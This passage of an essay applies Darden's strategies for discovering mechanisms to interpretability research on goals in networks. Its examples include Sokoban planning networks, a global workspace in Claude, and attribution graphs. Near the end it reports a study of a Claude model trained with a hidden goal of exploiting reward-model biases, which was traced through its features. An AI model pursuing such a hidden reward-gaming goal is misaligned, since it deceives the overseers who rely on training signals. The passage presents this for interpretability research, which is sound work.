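Scientists can construct a schema by taking several past theories and dropping the details that differ. For example, one mathematical description covers water, sound and light waves. According to Darden, such a description becomes a mechanism schema only when someone adds what the mechanism produces, a stage where it starts or ends, and some parts or activities.

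Analogies are another source of schemas. The psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed molecular biologists at work and found that they often used analogies to similar mechanisms in their own field or a neighbouring one. They used more distant analogies mainly to make a point or to teach new staff. For example, Francis Crick compared the ribosome, the particle that assembles proteins, to the head of a tape recorder moving along a tape. Darden knows of no evidence that this comparison helped anyone discover what ribosomes do. If Dunbar's finding carries over to interpretability, mechanisms already found in other networks should help researchers more than comparisons with human ambition.

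Scientists can also sketch the roles they expect in a mechanism before they know what fills them. In 1952 James Watson sketched how cells make proteins, starting with DNA and ending with the finished protein. Between them he put RNA, which somehow carried the DNA's pattern out of the cell nucleus, although he didn't know how this stage worked.

The selection schema, which Darden developed with Joseph Cain, shows how far abstraction can stretch a schema. Something produces variants, the variants face a challenge that affects them differently, and some of them benefit as a result. Scientists can fill these roles with finches or with cells of the immune system:

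| Role | Natural selection | Clonal selection |
|---|---|---|
| Variants | Finches with beaks of different sizes | Immune cells, each with its own type of receptor |
| Selective interaction | In a drought, finches have to crack hard seeds | A foreign molecule binds to the receptors that fit it |
| Differential benefit | Finches with stout beaks survive and breed more | The cells with fitting receptors multiply and release matching antibodies |

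The selection schema is useful in immunology because there is an alternative to it. Some immunologists had supposed that a foreign molecule acts as a mould and gives the antibody its shape. Darden calls such mechanisms instructive, because the environment supplies an instruction instead of selecting among existing variants. A scientist with an instructive schema looks for a part that can receive the instruction and build something to match, while one with the selection schema looks for a source of variety that exists before the foreign molecule arrives. They would run different experiments, even though both schemas start from the observation that antibodies fit their targets.

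### A schema with a role missing

Biochemists who studied protein synthesis already had a schema that worked well for other molecules. In the schema's simplest form, two reactants combine into a product. When the reaction needs energy, enzymes first help turn the reactants into a high-energy intermediate, which then forms the product. Joining amino acids into a protein takes energy, so biochemists looked for high-energy forms of amino acids.

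Such forms do exist, so the schema was partly right. But it had no role for nucleic acids, the family that includes DNA and RNA. They are neither reactants nor products in protein synthesis, yet they determine the order of the amino acids. With 20 kinds of amino acid, a chain of 100 can have 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) orders, and the schema explains the bonds equally well in all of them. When biochemists isolated the high-energy intermediate, they were surprised to find it attached to RNA. They eventually had to combine their schema with another one that molecular biologists had developed by starting from DNA.

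The biochemists could have noticed the gap earlier by listing the features of a finished protein and asking which role in the schema accounted for each. Energy and enzymes accounted for the strong bonds, but nothing accounted for the order of the amino acids.

The same check works on the maze network. A schema in which the network efficiently plans a route to the cheese has no role that explains why cheese that looks close attracts the network more. Either the network plans badly in a particular way, or something other than planning also affects its choices.

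### Three schemas for pursuing a goal

The best-known schema comes from Hubinger and colleagues' account of mesa-optimizers, networks that search for whatever scores high on an objective they represent. One part of the network must propose candidates, another must predict what each would lead to, and a third must score the predicted results against the objective. Something must then turn the best-scoring candidate into action.

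If the warehouse robot works this way, its activations should at some point represent routes that it considers but doesn't take. Representations of these rejected routes are the most useful thing to look for, because a robot with only learned responses doesn't need them. A researcher should also be able to change how the robot scores an outcome and see its choices change in warehouses with different layouts.

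Shard theory, which Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed in 2022 mainly to explain human values, gives a different list of roles. On this theory, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it, in situations like the one where it arrived. After a lot of training, the learner has many partly separate influences on its decisions, called shards, each active in certain contexts. The roles are the triggers that activate the shards, the shards themselves, and some way of combining them when several are active at once.

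To look for shards in the robot, a researcher could try to weaken one tendency without disturbing the rest. For instance, she might suppress the robot's pull toward a charger it can see and find that it still sets off for one out of sight. The maze network's behavior fits this schema well, since cheese and corner attract it to different degrees in different mazes, but it would also fit a single objective that gives some value to both. To distinguish the two, she could check whether the network trades cheese against corner at the same rate everywhere. The rate would be constant under a single objective, while separate shards could make it depend on what is in view.

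A third schema, the persona schema, applies mainly to language models. A model first learns to continue text by all kinds of writers, and later training gets it to write mostly as one character, a helpful assistant. In this schema, goals belong to the character, and the model pursues them because the character would. The schema has three roles to fill, which are a representation of the character, something that selects the character based on training and the prompt, and something that turns the character's traits into choices.

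If the agent that cuts prices in its online shop is playing a ruthless shopkeeper, some pattern of activation should persist across quite different tasks. Changing that pattern should alter how the agent treats suppliers and complaints as well as how it sets prices. A pattern that affects only prices would better fit a narrower goal.

The three schemas predict different results, but a network could combine them, just as explaining protein synthesis turned out to require two schemas. A persona might supply the objective for a search, or one shard might start a search while another turns the robot away from forklifts without a search. Researchers can therefore test roles one by one instead of accepting or rejecting a whole schema.

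### Plans in a box-pushing network

Researchers have tested a planning schema most thoroughly on networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which a character must push every box on a grid onto a target square. The character cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The networks have an architecture called DRC, which processes each position several times before choosing a move. Their training is model-free, meaning that they are not given a model of how moves change the board.

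Earlier researchers had noticed that DRC networks solve more puzzles when they get extra time before the first move. Planning could explain this, but so could learned rules of thumb that benefit from extra processing. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for planning inside one of these networks. On their definition, a network plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and is influenced by them when it acts. They looked for evidence of each of these three roles.

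The researchers first had to guess what a plan would consist of. They proposed that, for every square, the network represents the direction from which the character will next step onto it and the direction in which the character will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values, the four directions and "never". They then trained linear probes, which can only weight and add activations, to predict these values from the 32 activations at a single square in one layer.

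The probes did far better than similar probes that received the board itself, so the network had computed information about its future moves that such simple probes could not compute from the board. When Bush and colleagues made the network wait five steps before its first move, the plans they decoded became steadily more accurate during the wait.

To test whether the plans affect behavior, the researchers built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the character, and 200 more with a short and a long route for a box. The network normally takes the short route. The researchers added the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long one. When they did this in the network's last layer, the network solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of cases for the character and 80.6% for the box. Patterns from untrained probes, scaled to a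 similar size, succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1% of cases. The 27.8% figure varied widely between random probes, so the comparison is clearer for the box.

The evidence for evaluation is weaker. Bush and colleagues show examples in which the decoded plan first follows an obvious but blocked route and then changes to a longer one that works. A network that evaluates plans should do this, but the examples don't show what carries out the evaluation.

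*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke et al., 2024) examined another DRC network and found a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traced how the same network builds this plan. The 2025 study inspected all 96 channels of the network's internal state and classified 59 as path channels. A typical path channel stands for one direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box or the character will move in that direction from there.

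They tested this classification by erasing what the channels carried over from one round of processing to the next. Erasing it in the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased it in a random 37 of the path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

They then examined the weights that connect the channels and found that the network extends paths forward from boxes and backward from targets, one square at a time. Where a path runs into a wall, the network assigns a negative value, which spreads back along the path and erases it, leaving room for another. If two paths compete for the same square, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. When the researchers cut the connections that cause this suppression in a level with two equally good paths, both paths stayed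 active.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to adapt the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, to larger ones. They reasoned that on larger boards its paths would fade before they connected, so they multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4. The network then solved a 40 × 40 level. They also found the same kinds of connections in four other networks that they trained separately.

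The researchers conclude that they have found a real mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function in its path channels. The evidence for search is very good, because the network builds alternatives and discards some of them. The evidence for an explicitly represented objective is less complete. Training penalized the network 0.1 points per step, which favored short paths, but the path channels don't record how long a path is. The network usually takes the shorter path because it connects a box to a target first. The researchers could exploit this to make the network take the longer path.

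So the network prefers short paths because of how its parts are organized, although nothing in it represents the value of shortness. A researcher who followed the search schema strictly would have a grey box labelled "scores path length" and could keep looking for a component that does not exist. The same could be true of a preference for recharging or for cheese, which is one more reason not to assume that an empty role in the schema is filled by an undiscovered part.

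The targets are a better candidate for an explicit objective, because the network has channels that mark their positions and it starts paths from them. But the cheese channels also marked a target's position. A stronger test would separate the target squares from a feature that usually goes with them, such as their colour, and check whether the backward paths start from the squares or from that other feature.

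### A schema from cognitive science

Sokoban has a board, so researchers could look for plans square by square. Language models have no such layout, so researchers have had to borrow roles from elsewhere. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2026) takes its roles from a theory of the human brain.

According to global workspace theory, specialised processors do most of the brain's work, separately and without our awareness. A small amount of information enters a shared workspace, where many processors can use it. Gurnee and colleagues listed five properties that the contents of a workspace should have. A person can report the contents, bring them to mind deliberately, reason with them and use them for many different tasks, and they are only a small part of what the brain processes.

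The researchers used the first property to find candidates. They wanted patterns of activation that make a model ready to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it. If *h*(ℓ, *t*) is the list of activations at layer ℓ and word position *t*, they computed

*J*(ℓ) = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′)/∂*h*(ℓ, *t*),

which measures how a small change at that layer affects the last layer at the same position or a later one (*t*′ ≥ *t*). They averaged this over positions and a thousand texts, so that what remained was a general readiness to say the word and not an effect of one context. The model's own output step then links each word in its vocabulary to a pattern in layer ℓ. At any moment, only around 25 of these patterns are meaningfully active.

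The researchers had selected these patterns for their effect on what the model says, which, as they acknowledge, partly guaranteed the link to reporting. The other properties might not have appeared. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" was active although the word appeared in neither the question nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time.

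To test whether many processes can use the same pattern, the researchers made the same kind of swap in different types of questions, such as replacing "France" with "China" in questions about capitals, languages and continents. This worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the swap's strength. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, so this role is only partly filled.

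The clearest evidence that the workspace is selective comes from passages in Spanish. After researchers swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when it had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The model must therefore have information about the language outside the swapped patterns.

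Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, checked the remaining roles in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They said that the first draft had not demonstrated ignition, in which information enters the brain's workspace either suddenly and completely or not at all. They also noted that 25 active concepts is far more than the three or four items people can usually hold in mind, and that the model lacks the loops that keep activity going in the brain.

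Some of these gaps led to experiments, much as Darden recommends. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model ambiguous evidence and found that early layers represented the ambiguity, while the workspace patterns in later layers quickly settled on one possibility. They also found that the 25 concepts belong to only about six distinct ideas. Dehaene and colleagues still think it is unclear whether the limits resemble human ones. They have a stake in the theory's success but, to their credit, proposed tests it could have failed.

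The Intrinsic Perspective's *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* also objects to the comparison, calling the set of patterns an unfalsifiable tracker of consciousness. This would be a serious problem for a claim about subjective experience, but Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that. Their claims about what the patterns do are falsifiable, and the weak results for numbers show that such claims can fail a test.

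A workspace could be where a goal is active, but it is not a goal, because no part of the schema scores outcomes. When Claude wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, the pattern for its planned rhyme, "fight", was active at the start of the line. Replacing that pattern with the one for "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning light". The model also changed the word before the rhyme, so the pattern represented an outcome and steered the model toward it. On the broad definition, this is a goal, though it lasts for only one line.

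The study also bears on the persona schema. Gurnee and colleagues compared a model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant. After this training, reactions typical of the assistant, such as concern about safety, appeared in the workspace while the model was still reading the user's message. When the model played a different character, a pattern for "fictional" became active. These results suggest that the assistant's point of view influences how the model reads as well as what it writes. They do not show that one representation of the assistant produces all these reactions, as a persona would have to.

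### Schemas that fit too easily

A schema with loosely described roles can fit almost any network. For example, someone could describe the robot that has only learned responses as searching for the movement with the highest score, by giving a score of 1 to whatever movement it makes in each situation and 0 to all others. This description would fit every movement the robot has already made but could not be used to predict the next one.

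Interpretability researchers try to avoid such empty descriptions by testing whether a network's internal steps match those of a proposed algorithm. In causal abstraction, they use an alignment map to pair each variable in the algorithm with part of the network's activations. They then patch in activations from a second input and check whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. For example, if the proposed algorithm compares the robot's distances to two chargers, patching in the activations for a distance in another warehouse should send the robot to the other charger whenever this changes the result of the comparison.

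Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether tests like this single out one explanation. They trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. One such function is "exactly one of the two inputs is on". A network could compute it by checking that at least one input is on and that they are not both on. It could also get the same outputs by checking whether either the first input alone or the second input alone is on.

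Examining a network's internals often did not narrow the possible explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits in the same network could reproduce its behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms passed the causal test on the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of the network's activations. These networks were tiny. A large network that handles varied tasks might be consistent with fewer algorithms, but it also contains far more possible circuits, too many to list and check.

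Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved more generally, in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, that under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network matches any algorithm if there is no limit on how complicated the alignment map can be. The robot shows roughly how this can happen. Its early layers hold the camera image and the battery reading, and a powerful enough map could work out the best route to the charger from these. The researcher would then report that the early layers represent the best route, even though her map computed it.

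Researchers usually guard against this by allowing only linear maps, which can do little calculation of their own. Bush and colleagues, for example, used linear probes with only 160 parameters each. But this approach assumes that networks represent features linearly. If a network represents the value of recharging in some other way, a linear map may miss it. If researchers allow more complicated maps, Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept in return for a better match.

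Ayonrinde and Jaburi instead require an explanation to match the network's activations at each layer, as well as its outputs. This requirement would rule out an account in which the robot compares two routes before the layers that distinguish them. It cannot replace a limit on the maps, though, because someone still has to translate the explanation's terms into activations before checking whether they match the network's.

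Méloux and colleagues also point to a framework that calls for several complementary kinds of evidence. In the Sokoban research, for example, Taufeeque and colleagues could read the plan from single channels, so they hardly needed a map. They then erased the channels, traced the weights between them and got the network to solve a much larger board. Another algorithm might pass one of these tests by luck, but it would have difficulty passing them all.

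A researcher with a schema for goals can add her own checks. Before she looks at the activations, she can write down which outcomes she thinks the robot scores, and she can keep the same scores when she tests the robot in a new warehouse. She can run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, where a match would show that her method finds goals that aren't there. She can also put as much effort into fitting the shard schema as the search schema. If both fit equally well, her experiments so far don't distinguish them, and she can look for a situation in which they predict different movements.

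## Assembling modules and reasoning from stage to stage

When no schema for goals fits the warehouse robot's network, or several fit equally well, a researcher may still recognise a few of its components from other networks and know what happens just before the wheels turn. Darden describes two strategies for working from such partial knowledge. In modular subassembly, a scientist combines known kinds of component into a hypothetical mechanism. In forward and backward chaining, she infers the next stage of a mechanism from an earlier one, or an earlier stage from a later one. Once she has a fairly complete hypothesis, she can also build a working copy of the mechanism and see whether it behaves like the original.

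### A new module and the mechanisms it made possible

Biologists know many kinds of component that recur, such as receptors, enzymes and repressors. Evolution tends to copy and modify what already exists, so a component found in one organism often has relatives in others. Darden (2008), in *Mechanisms and Models*, gives the example of homeobox genes, which control the development of the front and back parts of the body. Biologists discovered them in fruit flies and quickly found almost identical DNA sequences in mice and humans.

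A new kind of module also lets scientists propose mechanisms they could not assemble before. Cells ordinarily copy DNA into RNA. In 1970 biologists discovered reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA back into DNA. Some viruses use it to copy their genes into the DNA of the cells they infect. The discovery also raised the possibility that other changes in a cell might be recorded in its DNA.

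In 1988 John Cairns and colleagues made the controversial claim that bacteria facing a challenge produced more of the mutations that would help them survive it. In one mechanism they suggested, the cell makes varied RNA copies of a gene, monitors which copy works best, and uses reverse transcriptase to write that copy back into its DNA. Nobody found a component that did the monitoring, and later research showed that reverse transcriptase played no part in producing these mutations. Ted Steele and colleagues proposed a mechanism in which the same enzyme might help animals pass on improved antibody genes to their offspring. Darden calls this proposal "a wild idea" with little evidence behind it.

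Cairns and colleagues were right that reverse transcriptase does what their proposal needed, but the proposal failed because a module's existence doesn't show that a particular mechanism uses it. The familiar enzyme may also have made the proposal look more complete than it was, since the monitoring step was a black box. A researcher who assembles a hypothesis from known modules should therefore judge it by its least familiar part.

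### A library of modules for networks

The best-known module in language models is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in models of many sizes in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. Suppose a text mentions "Orla Finch" and later repeats "Orla". An attention head in an early layer has marked each word with the word before it, so "Finch" carries the mark "after Orla". At the second "Orla", an induction head in a later layer finds the word with that mark and makes the model more likely to write "Finch" next.

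In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) tested whether a model uses the same components for different tasks. They compared the circuits that GPT-2 medium uses to work out which person in a sentence receives something and which colour an object in a list has. The circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. The model was poor at the colour task, and the researchers suspected that some of the shared heads were not working properly. To repair the colour circuit, they used what they knew about the module from the first task and adjusted four heads to behave as they did there. Accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%.

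Unlike related species, separately trained networks have no common ancestor. A module may still recur in them because they have similar architectures and learned from similar data. A model made by training an existing one further does inherit its parts, so a library of modules from the older model should be most reliable there. The library would be much less reliable for the warehouse robot, whose network might not have attention heads.

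The library also lacks a standard module that scores outcomes, which is the part that matters most for goals, although it includes heads that copy, compare and suppress. The closest candidates are the connections that extend and erase paths in the Sokoban network. Taufeeque and colleagues also found such connections in four other networks. A hypothesis that joins several well-understood heads to a component that "evaluates the result" therefore depends on a part that is not an established module, as did the hypothesis Cairns and colleagues proposed.

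### Protein synthesis from both ends

Chaining needs less prior knowledge than assembling modules, because a scientist can start from a single stage. She looks for properties of its parts that would allow particular activities, then asks what those activities would produce. The standard example is the structure of DNA, whose two strands hold together because the bases on one carry weak electric charges that match those on the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Molecular Biology* (2005) recounts that James Watson and Francis Crick noted in 1953 that this pairing "immediately suggests a possible copying mechanism". If the strands separate, each can attract matching bases, forming two identical double helices.

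Protein synthesis was harder to work out because the DNA it starts from is so different from the protein it produces. DNA is a sequence of four kinds of base, and a protein is a chain of twenty kinds of amino acid. *An Historical Account of Protein Synthesis, with Current Overtones* reports that Paul Zamecnik and Ivan Frantz ended a 1950 summary of the field with a Robert Frost couplet about people who dance in a ring and suppose while the secret sits in the middle.

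*Strategies in the interfield discovery of the mechanism of protein synthesis* (Darden and Craver, 2002) uses the case to show how two groups of scientists can close such a gap from opposite sides. Biochemists started from the finished protein and reasoned that amino acids in a high-energy form must come just before it.

An earlier attempt to reason backward had gone wrong. From the 1930s to the early 1950s, many biochemists thought that the enzymes that digest proteins also make them, by catalyzing the same reaction in reverse. Fry (2022), in *Crick's Adaptor Hypothesis and the Discovery of Transfer RNA*, notes that this theory survived for years even though energy calculations contradicted it. Biochemists had inferred a bond-forming activity from the final stage and assigned it to enzymes they already knew.

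Zamecnik's laboratory made progress by taking the cell apart. Philip Siekevitz broke up rat liver cells, added radioactive amino acids and measured how much radioactivity ended up in protein. He then separated the mixture in a centrifuge. Neither the fraction containing small particles, later called ribosomes, nor the remaining fluid could make protein by itself, but together they made as much as the whole mixture. The fluid therefore contained something essential. In it, Mahlon Hoagland, Zamecnik and their colleagues found enzymes that put amino acids into a high-energy form. They then found that these enzymes attach the amino acids to small RNA molecules, now called transfer RNA. This was a surprise, because the biochemists' reaction schema had no role for RNA.

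Molecular biologists were meanwhile reasoning forward from DNA. The physicist George Gamow proposed that amino acids fit directly into diamond-shaped cavities between the bases. He counted twenty kinds of cavity, which matched the number of amino acids only by coincidence. Crick objected that nothing about the shape of DNA could distinguish similar amino acids such as valine and leucine. DNA offers a pattern of sites for hydrogen bonds and little else. He inferred that each amino acid must first join a small adaptor molecule, probably RNA, that can bond to those sites, and that about twenty enzymes must do the joining.

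Transfer RNA turned out to be Crick's adaptor, although he did not recognise it at first because it was larger than he had expected. The sequence of stages from DNA to protein still lacked a known carrier to take the order of the bases from DNA to the ribosomes. The proportions of the bases in ribosomal RNA did not match those in DNA, which was evidence against the assumption that ribosomal RNA was this carrier. Scientists had assumed so partly because their instruments could not detect the rarer kinds of RNA. Nirenberg describes how he set out to test for a separate messenger by adding RNA or DNA to an extract of bacteria and seeing whether the extract made more protein. DNA from the Beginning's *RNA is an intermediary between DNA and protein* explains that Sydney Brenner showed the missing carrier to be an unstable messenger RNA.

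Fry's account of this history is less favourable to chaining. He says Hoagland and Zamecnik worked with "no guiding theory" and had not heard of Crick's hypothesis when they did the decisive experiments. Most researchers ignored or doubted the hypothesis, and Watson wrote to Crick that he disliked adaptors. Darden claims only that scientists could have used her strategies, so this history does not refute her claim. But it means the case is better evidence for separating and recombining parts than for inferring the next part by thought.

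The case also shows what backward chaining can miss. A biochemist who traces a protein's amino acids back to their source arrives at free amino acids and never reaches DNA, because DNA determines only the order of the amino acids and does not become part of the protein. Biochemists knew that the order needed explaining (Stegmann 2016), but they could not explain it by tracing the material. Anyone reasoning backward has to ask both where the material came from and what selected its arrangement.

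### Backward from a word

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) is the classic example of backward chaining in a language model. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and continues it with "Mary". The researchers measured performance by how much higher the model scored "Mary" than "John" as the next word, a difference that averaged 3.56 over many such sentences.

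They began at the output and looked for the attention heads that affect this difference directly. To find them, they replaced the signal along one route through the network with the signal from a sentence with other names, and left the other routes unchanged. The most important heads, which the researchers called name movers, attended to "Mary" and copied the name to the output.

Wang and colleagues asked why the name movers attended to "Mary" and not "John", rather than following the copied name further back, which would have led only to the word "Mary" in the sentence. They found four heads that steer the name movers away from whichever name has already appeared twice. They then asked how those four heads detect the repetition, and found that they rely on heads that respond to duplicate words, and on induction heads and the earlier heads that supply them with marks. The induction heads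 and their suppliers were already known as a module that predicts the next word, but here they helped to detect a repeated name.

Their final circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including some that compensate when others fail. When the researchers replaced the contributions of all the other heads with averages, 87% of the difference in scores remained. The procedure is still used, although GPT-2 small is now a very old model and the task is simple. Conmy and colleagues (2023) automated much of it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using a program that starts at the output and removes each connection that makes little difference.

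### How an attribution graph works

Attention heads are often too coarse to treat as single parts in a large model, because one head can perform several functions. Anthropic researchers therefore developed attribution graphs, which trace a single answer back through features. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) sets out the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku.

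The researchers first train a substitute for the blocks of neurons in the model's layers. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it learns to predict the neurons' output instead of reconstructing their activations, and a feature in one layer can contribute to the output of all later layers. They then run the model on one prompt, keep the attention patterns fixed from that run, and add an error term wherever the substitute's output differs from the original's. With these adjustments, the substitute gives exactly the same answer as the model.

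Fixing the attention patterns makes the arithmetic simple. If feature *s* has activation *a*ₛ and its connection to a later feature *t* has weight *w*ₛₜ, it contributes

*a*ₛ × *w*ₛₜ

to the input of *t*. The total input is the sum of such contributions, plus a constant. Each contribution becomes an arrow in the graph, which runs from the words of the prompt through the features to the possible next words. The researchers remove features and arrows that have little influence on the answer, group features with similar meanings by hand, and test the resulting account by changing those features in the original model.

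In one example, they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph led back from the model's answer, "Austin", to features for Texas and for naming a capital, and from the Texas features to "Dallas". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

The last step is necessary because an arrow shows what a feature contributed, which can differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a feature for "turn to the charger" receives 2 from "battery low" and 2 from "charger in view". If its constant is 0, its activation is 4, and removing either contribution leaves 2. If its constant is −3, its activation is 1, and removing either contribution turns it off. Both graphs would show the same two arrows at the same size, but the robot needs both conditions only in the second case.

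Lindsey and colleagues say that the method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even these successes captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The paper's examples are therefore not a fair sample of how often the method works. They do show that backward chaining can work in a deployed model, which the research on GPT-2 small could not show.

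### Building a copy

A chain of plausible stages may still leave something out, and one way to check is to build the mechanism. Rabiza calls this recomposition, an optional stage that Bechtel and Abrahamsen add after decomposition and localization. Scientists put what they have learned about the parts into a mathematical or computational model and run it. Siekevitz did something similar with real components when he recombined the fractions of liver cells.

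Cammarata and colleagues' hand-built curve detectors are the clearest example in a neural network. To set the weights by hand, they had to specify numerically every step from simple patterns to lines to curves, whereas in a diagram they could have left a box labelled "combines lines somehow".

A copy that works shows that the proposed parts are enough to produce the behaviour, but the original could still produce it differently, just as a program can find the same edges in an image through different lists of sub-tasks. Comparing mistakes is therefore more informative than comparing successes. If a researcher suspects that the warehouse robot stores a value for each location and turns toward higher values, she can build a small network that does this, with the highest value at the lamp. The copy should get stuck behind the same shelves as the original and follow the lamp when someone moves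 it. She can also build a second copy with the highest value at the charger and a third with only learned responses, and see which of the three makes the original's mistakes.

Large language models are far too complicated to build by hand, but training can build a partial copy, such as the substitute model behind an attribution graph. Without the error terms, this copy is fairly poor. Ameisen and colleagues found that their largest substitute for an 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on about half of their test prompts. The error terms make the match exact on the prompt under study, but only by adding back what the features don't explain.

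### Where a goal drops out of the chain

Each error term is a gap in the chain, because an arrow leading back to it shows that something contributed but not what it was. The fixed attention patterns leave another kind of gap, since the graph shows what information moved from one word to another but not why the model attended to that word. Wang and colleagues found the heads that choose between "Mary" and "John" by asking this question. A researcher whose graph omits it misses part of the mechanism, as does a biochemist who follows only the amino acids. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath et al., 2025) extends the graphs to show which features cause a head to attend to a particular word.

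Much of a goal's effect on behavior may well come through such choices. An agent that runs a shop and wants to win customers might read a long report and pay attention mainly to the complaints about prices. A researcher who traces its decision to cut prices back to those complaints will have a correct causal chain, but she won't have found what made the agent focus on them.

Branching causes a more practical difficulty. If every feature has ten important causes and the chain has six stages, there are a million routes back from the answer. Researchers have to discard small contributions to make the graph readable, and a goal that slightly affects each of hundreds of features could disappear from it even if the combined effect is large. Loops are easier. Darden suggests treating any stage of a cycle that researchers can isolate as the start, so someone studying the robot can begin with one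 camera image and stop at the next movement.

In 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a global workspace in Claude using a method that depends less on any single chain. It also works backward from the output, but it averages over many texts, so it is better suited to finding patterns that keep the same role in many situations, as a lasting goal should. However, these patterns correspond to single words, so the method could miss a goal that no single word expresses well.

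Lindsey and colleagues came closest to tracing a goal when they made graphs of a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that their company had trained to have a hidden goal. The goal was to get high scores from the reward model, a program that scores answers during training, by exploiting its supposed biases. One supposed bias was giving higher scores to poems that refer to themselves. When Haiku wrote a poem, features representing the reward model's biases contributed to its adding a verse about the poem. Suppressing these features stopped the behaviour.

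The features were also active in conversations that had nothing to do with reward models or their biases. The researchers concluded that training had built the goal into the model's representation of the assistant it plays. This fits the persona schema and explains why the goal doesn't belong to one stage in a sequence. In the Dallas example, "Texas" comes after "Dallas" and before "Austin". The hidden goal was present from the start of the assistant's reply and could influence any later step, much as the temperature of a cell affects every reaction in it.

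The graph of the poem was easier to interpret because the researchers already knew the goal. Someone who did not know it might assume that a feature that is always active represents the format of a conversation, and remove it from the graph. To avoid this, she could compare graphs from very different requests, such as a poem, a recipe and a piece of code, and look for features that contribute to something different in each. She could also run the same requests through the model as it was before the extra training to see which contributions are new.

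Neither comparison will help if the goal is not a feature. If a language model's preference lay in its weights, as the maze network's preference for cheese might, it would appear in an attribution graph only as the size of certain arrows. The researcher could follow every arrow back to the prompt without passing through anything labelled as a goal. She would have to compare many graphs to learn why the arrows from some outcomes are consistently larger than those from others.

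## Anomaly resolution as diagnosis and repair

A researcher with a hypothesis about a network's goal will sooner or later get a result that conflicts with it. Suppose she suppresses units in the warehouse robot's network that she thinks encode the value of being at the charger. If she is right, the robot should stop driving to the charger when its battery runs low, but it still goes there most of the time. Instead of dropping the hypothesis or ignoring the result, she can use Darden's strategies for resolving anomalies to find out which of her assumptions failed and change that one.

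### Finding the fault before fixing it

In *Reasoning Strategies in Molecular Biology* (1994), Darden and Cook compare anomaly resolution with debugging a program or working out why a car has broken down. A mechanic finds the faulty part before she redesigns or replaces it. Darden had set out this approach in *Strategies for Anomaly Resolution* (1992).

The scientist first confirms the anomaly, since one odd result may be due to chance. She then asks whether the fault lies in the experiment or in the hypothesis. Raymond Pearl and Frank Surface faced this question in 1910, when they were crossing two breeds of chicken in Maine. They expected half the hens from one type of cross to have barred feathers, but only 4 of 23 did. Chance alone would produce a shortage that large about once in 770 tries. Thieves had taken many birds over the summer, and barred hens looked like a locally prized breed,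 so Pearl and Surface put the shortage down mainly to theft, a fault in the experiment, and kept their theory of inheritance.

If the experiment seems sound, the scientist writes out the hypothesis as separate modules, usually the steps of a process, and tries to locate the one that failed. She thinks of alternatives to that module and tests them. If none works, she tries another module.

Many philosophers have doubted that anyone can locate a fault in this way. A prediction normally depends on several assumptions together, so its failure shows only that at least one of them is false, a problem most associated with Pierre Duhem and W. V. Quine. With four assumptions, there are 2⁴ − 1 = 15 combinations that could be false, and there is no logical reason to prefer any of them. Darden grants that a scientist could in principle change any part of a theory, but points out that scientists do locate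 faults in practice. The more they can check the modules separately, the easier this is. For the robot, a researcher can record whether the battery units respond to a low battery before she looks at anything later in the network.

It also helps to know what kind of fault to expect, because different faults need different repairs. Craver and Darden distinguish three kinds of faulty mechanism schema. A superficial schema, such as "the robot has a drive to recharge", labels the phenomenon without describing what produces it. An incomplete schema leaves out parts or stages, and an incorrect one includes parts or activities that the mechanism doesn't have. A researcher who has only a label has to look inside the network before there is any module to repair, while one with an incomplete schema can keep what she has and add to it.

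### The missing yellow mice

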